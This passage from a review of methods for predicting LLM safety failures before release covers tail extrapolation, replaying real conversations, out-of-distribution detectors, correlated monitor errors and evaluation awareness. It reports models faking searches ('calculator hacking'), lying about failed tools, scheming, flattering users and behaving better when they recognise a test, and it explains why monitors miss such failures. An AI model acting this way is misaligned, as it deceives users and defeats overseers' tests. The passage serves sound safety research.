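The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail, the small share of queries with the highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest score follows the type called Gumbel, which implies a straight line far enough into the tail. They justify this by analogy with the regular way a model's loss falls during training, so the main support for the assumption is how well the forecasts work. The line would give wrong forecasts if a small cluster of queries were much riskier than the rest and too rare to appear in the test set. Because it is fitted to only ten points, it also depends heavily on which queries the developer happened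 to test.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries against results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. In most tests, they asked versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The comparison method assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was off, converted from average errors in orders of magnitude.

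| Forecast | Extrapolated tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from the extrapolated tail were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for those from the bell curve. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

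To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. However, a real harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half. Importance sampling could make such measurements practical at lower probabilities, and Angell and colleagues propose combining it with the forecasts.

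Both methods assume that the test queries come from the same source as later queries. Angell and colleagues put 30% of their 7,725 rewrites in a test set and used it to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the supposedly unseen queries had close paraphrases in the test set.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

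A developer who already runs a popular service can take test queries from its users. In a July 2026 OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled past ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies with each label is the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release.

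The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. The team fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The simplest test of the simulation is whether it can predict if a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. Among 13 cases of disallowed content in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). OpenAI's usual test set, which consists of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses were extremism cases in which neither model failed on any of the test prompts, so the results gave no direction. When smaller changes were included, the gap narrowed, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases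 and the usual test set in 16.

Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates was 0.91. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even assuming no change between releases could give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

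The simulation's largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation did show calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, and an automated review of the simulated replies would have found it before release.

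Plain replay can't reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Spotting an unfamiliar kind of failure takes more than one example. In its statistical test for GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its reviewers would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so the test could rule out only new failures that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly, and each simulation stopped after one reply.

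Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, which is importance sampling over inputs. A developer could also estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each replayed conversation instead of drawing one reply. This would detect failures that are rare on every input, as long as they are possible in the old conversations. A model with a new tool, for example, can fail in ways that were not possible in any earlier conversation.

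## Whether all such inputs can be found before release

A developer who draws up a list of a model's unpredictable inputs would like to know that the list is complete. The optimistic case for this rests on four premises:

1. The test inputs cover what users will send.
2. A detector can recognise inputs that are unlike the tests.
3. The predictor does not fail on the same inputs as the model.
4. The model acts in use as it did under test.

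If all four hold, every input either resembles one the developer has tested or sets off a warning. Otherwise, some unpredictable inputs can get through without a warning.

### Covering what users will send

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so developers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Most of these texts are gibberish, but one test cannot always stand for many similar inputs, because a model may behave differently on them. Angell and colleagues found, for example, that a harmless rewording can make a harmful answer thousands of times as likely. A certified radius can rule out such jumps, but only for classifiers and very small changes. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain behaviour that only certain inputs trigger and that no efficient test can find.

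A better reply is that the tests only need to represent real use, which a developer can sample by replaying past conversations. This works as long as future users resemble past ones. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested that assumption on WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They scored how similar sets of prompts were, from near 0 for very different sets to near 1 for similar ones. Random samples scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places only 0.05.

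They also trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of prompts and compared each with a copy trained on prompts like those in the test, using another model to judge the answers. The mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the sets came from different periods, and lost 87% and won 2% when they came from different user groups. Prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, so the change in prompts can't be the only cause of these losses. Language may explain part of the gap between places, because one sample prompt from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English. The comparisons measure the quality of answers rather than their predictability, but they suggest that test prompts from one city or one year would miss much of what other users send.

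Some of an agent's inputs do not exist when the developer tests it. An agent that books hotels takes web pages, tool results and messages from other agents as input. A hotel may write its page on the morning the agent reads it, and an attacker can write a page to exploit a particular model. The inputs also depend on the agent's earlier actions, since opening a different link leads to a different page. If each of 20 steps can return ten different results, a single request can lead to 10^20 different histories.

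*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The tool returns an error, but the assistant says it has added the task. A tester who had simulated only a working tool would never see this failure. Developers can make simulated tools fail too, but only in ways they think of. Differences between simulated and real software also caused most of the large errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

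### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Gaps in the tests would matter less if the system could recognise unfamiliar inputs and hold them back. An *out-of-distribution* input is unlike those used to train or calibrate a model or predictor. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarise news articles. A detector scores how unusual each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. Detectors are difficult to build because the developer usually has only familiar inputs to work with.

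Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable for a given range of possible unfamiliar inputs if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as it gets more familiar examples, whichever inputs from that range appear. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every possible range. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the same medical question could be either, the best decision depends on how common it is among unfamiliar inputs, which the training data does not show.

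Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. Unfamiliar inputs could still lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, so infinitely many boundaries between the two would fit any finite set of examples. The table gives their results for inputs represented as points in a space.

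| Assumption | Can a detector learn? | Is there a fixed number of examples that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A fixed gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for either kind of input | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a familiar region without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
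| The same, with familiar inputs spread continuously over the region | Yes | No |

The result for a fixed gap holds because every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one, so the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.

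Filling that region may take far too many examples. Suppose an embedding has 30 numbers between 0 and 1, the gap is 0.1 when measured by the largest change in any one number, and familiar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Each example then covers at most a fifth of each number's range, or 1/5^30 of the space, so the detector needs at least about 10^21 examples to accept nearly all familiar inputs. Real inputs probably occupy a much smaller part of the space, which would help explain why detectors work at all. It is less clear that text has such a gap, since one word can separate a safe request from an unsafe one. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

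Even where detection is possible in theory, common methods may measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. A detector based on the distance between activations reached an AUROC of only 0.537, close to chance. Training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped. Detectors based on uncertainty can flag familiar images that are ambiguous and miss unfamiliar ones that the classifier labels confidently. Larger models and more data did not remove these errors. Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers, and language models learn from much broader data, so the problem may be less severe for them.

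### Current detectors for language models

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent results. Its detector was built from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It converts each new prompt into three embeddings and measures how closely safe examples surround it. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts in the OffensEval collection, it wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, compared with 75% for the best competing method. The safe and harmful texts came from different collections, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. But it also reduced wrongful refusals by 75% on OR-Bench, a test for excessive caution, and differences between collections may not explain that reduction.

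Detection is harder when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have a similar style. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested detectors that keep a model to one subject by tracking how its activations change from layer to layer. The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99 when the unfamiliar texts came from clearly different sources. On CLINC150, which covers 150 narrow kinds of request, it was 0.74 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 0.84 for one with 9 billion. An existing method scored 0.87 and 0.85 respectively. To catch 95% of the requests outside the permitted range, these detectors would have to reject 48% to 83% of the permitted ones.

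Some of the detectors' errors show that the categories are unclear. A detector trained on business news accepted a technology article about Intel's profits, which a reader might also have called business news.

Feng and colleagues tested whether detectors help catch new kinds of misbehaviour. They trained a *guard model*, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on 85,164 conversations that included none of seven kinds of failure. They then added two detectors, one that measures how surprising the conversation's tokens are on average and one that measures how far its activations lie from those of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that each system caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe ones.

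| Kind of unsafe conversation | Guard model | Guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 91% | 91% |
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 70% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 3% | 2% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37% | 51% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 60% |
| Attempts to control the user | 83% | 90% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised the average across familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input from 38.8% to 45.7%. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31% to 39%. The system missed almost all the lies about tools, which are among the inputs that arise only during a task. Only a few words in such a conversation are unusual, so averaging over every word hides the signal.

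Training on more varied failures helped only in some cases. The team trained guard models on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure and tested them on the remaining one. Combining the data clearly improved detection of hidden tool use and scheming, but for most other kinds it did little better than pooling the detections of separate guard models, each trained on one added kind.

A model's behaviour can also be hard to predict on familiar inputs, as it was on many of the copyright requests in Larsen's tests. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss all such inputs.

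### Predictors that fail on the same inputs

A monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will catch a particular model's failures. Suppose a model fails on 2% of inputs and its monitor misses 5% of failures in tests. If both rates hold in use, 0.1% of inputs lead to an undetected failure. But if the monitor misses half of the failures in use because it misreads the same inputs as the model, the figure is 1%.

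Language models tend to share mistakes. If two models each chose a wrong answer at random on a question with four options, they would choose the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often than chance, and that this correlation is stronger for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

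Adding more judges therefore helps less than their number suggests. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine frontier judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of *n* judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If nine judges are equivalent to only two independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent ones.

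Using a different kind of judge does not necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, because the human raters whose scores served as the standard sometimes disagreed. Feng and colleagues also tried flagging a conversation if any of five guard models gave it a high enough score. The models' scores were so similar that the group did slightly worse than a single guard model on the unfamiliar failures.

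These studies mostly compare judges with each other, so they do not directly measure how often a monitor misses the failures of the model it watches. A monitor may also have an easier task than the model, since it can check, for example, whether a tool returned an error without being able to do the model's job. Feng and colleagues' detectors improved on the guard model, while four more guard models did not, probably because the detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is instead of repeating the same judgement. Probes are less independent of the model than most other predictors because they use its activations. If the model misreads a request, those activations may contain only the misreading. Probes also often transfer poorly to new material.

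### Acting differently under test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test rather than in real use. A model with this ability could behave better under test than it does with users. Suppose that it misbehaves in 0.1% of the tests that it recognises and in 2% of all other conversations. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the developer will measure a rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%,

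about a seventh of the rate that users will experience.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone would use the answer or score it, and the transcript's score was the share of replies that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across models, and within each family of closed models the newest had the highest AUROC. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall, though developers have since released newer models.

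Differences between the transcripts may partly explain these scores. The test transcripts included many short question-and-answer exercises, which are easy to recognise, while most of the agent transcripts came from real coding sessions. The researchers treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They did not test whether a model might hide what it recognises.

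A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. In *Value Leakage* (2026), however, telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all of them. Most tests give weaker cues than this, and without the announcement most models showed few clear signs of knowing they were being evaluated.

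Studies also disagree on whether remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning affect its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which this had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Neither result settles what happens when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

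OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that this awareness increasingly affects tests for deception and argues that evaluators need access to models' internals.

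*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. Replaying real conversations can make tests more realistic, but some signs of testing remain. In the *EvalDetectBench* study, how much a transcript looked like a test depended partly on which model had written it, even after another model regenerated up to nine of the last messages.

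Suppression has worked in a controlled case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved under test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had created the difference in behaviour themselves. A developer with an ordinary model has no such check, and the detectors that Donnelly and colleagues tested were too unreliable to provide one.

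### A more modest plan

A developer can do without a complete list of these inputs by restricting the model's uses, flagging unfamiliar inputs while it runs, and adding new failures to the list after release. An assistant that handles only hotel bookings needs to cover far fewer kinds of request than a general chatbot. Its tests need to represent only the permitted uses, although web pages and tool results can still introduce unexpected text.

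This plan depends heavily on recognising unfamiliar inputs, because the developer has deliberately left most kinds of input untested. It also needs a way to handle false alarms. If a service receives 100 million messages a day and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the service has to refuse a million harmless messages a day or send them to a safer model or a human reviewer.

Updating a detector can reduce false alarms quickly. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model with the activation-based detector flagged 98.4% of them. After the team added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data, the system flagged only 7.6% of the safe conversations and caught as many unsafe ones as before.

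*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the same idea to attacks, with a filter that flags unfamiliar prompts and then learns from them. The researchers tested the learning step on 992 jailbreak prompts that the filter had already identified correctly. The test therefore does not show how the filter would learn from an attack it missed. Someone else would have to notice the missed attack first, so a monitor with the same blind spots as the model would weaken this plan too.

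A model's tendency to behave differently under test matters less once the developer can observe real use, but it still affects the tests used to decide whether to release the model and which uses to permit. The developer also starts updating the model only after a failure has occurred. If a booking assistant quotes the wrong price once in 100,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten wrong quotes on the first day, and the developer can fix the problem before it does much harm. If the failure is a deleted database or instructions for a weapon, even one may be unacceptable.
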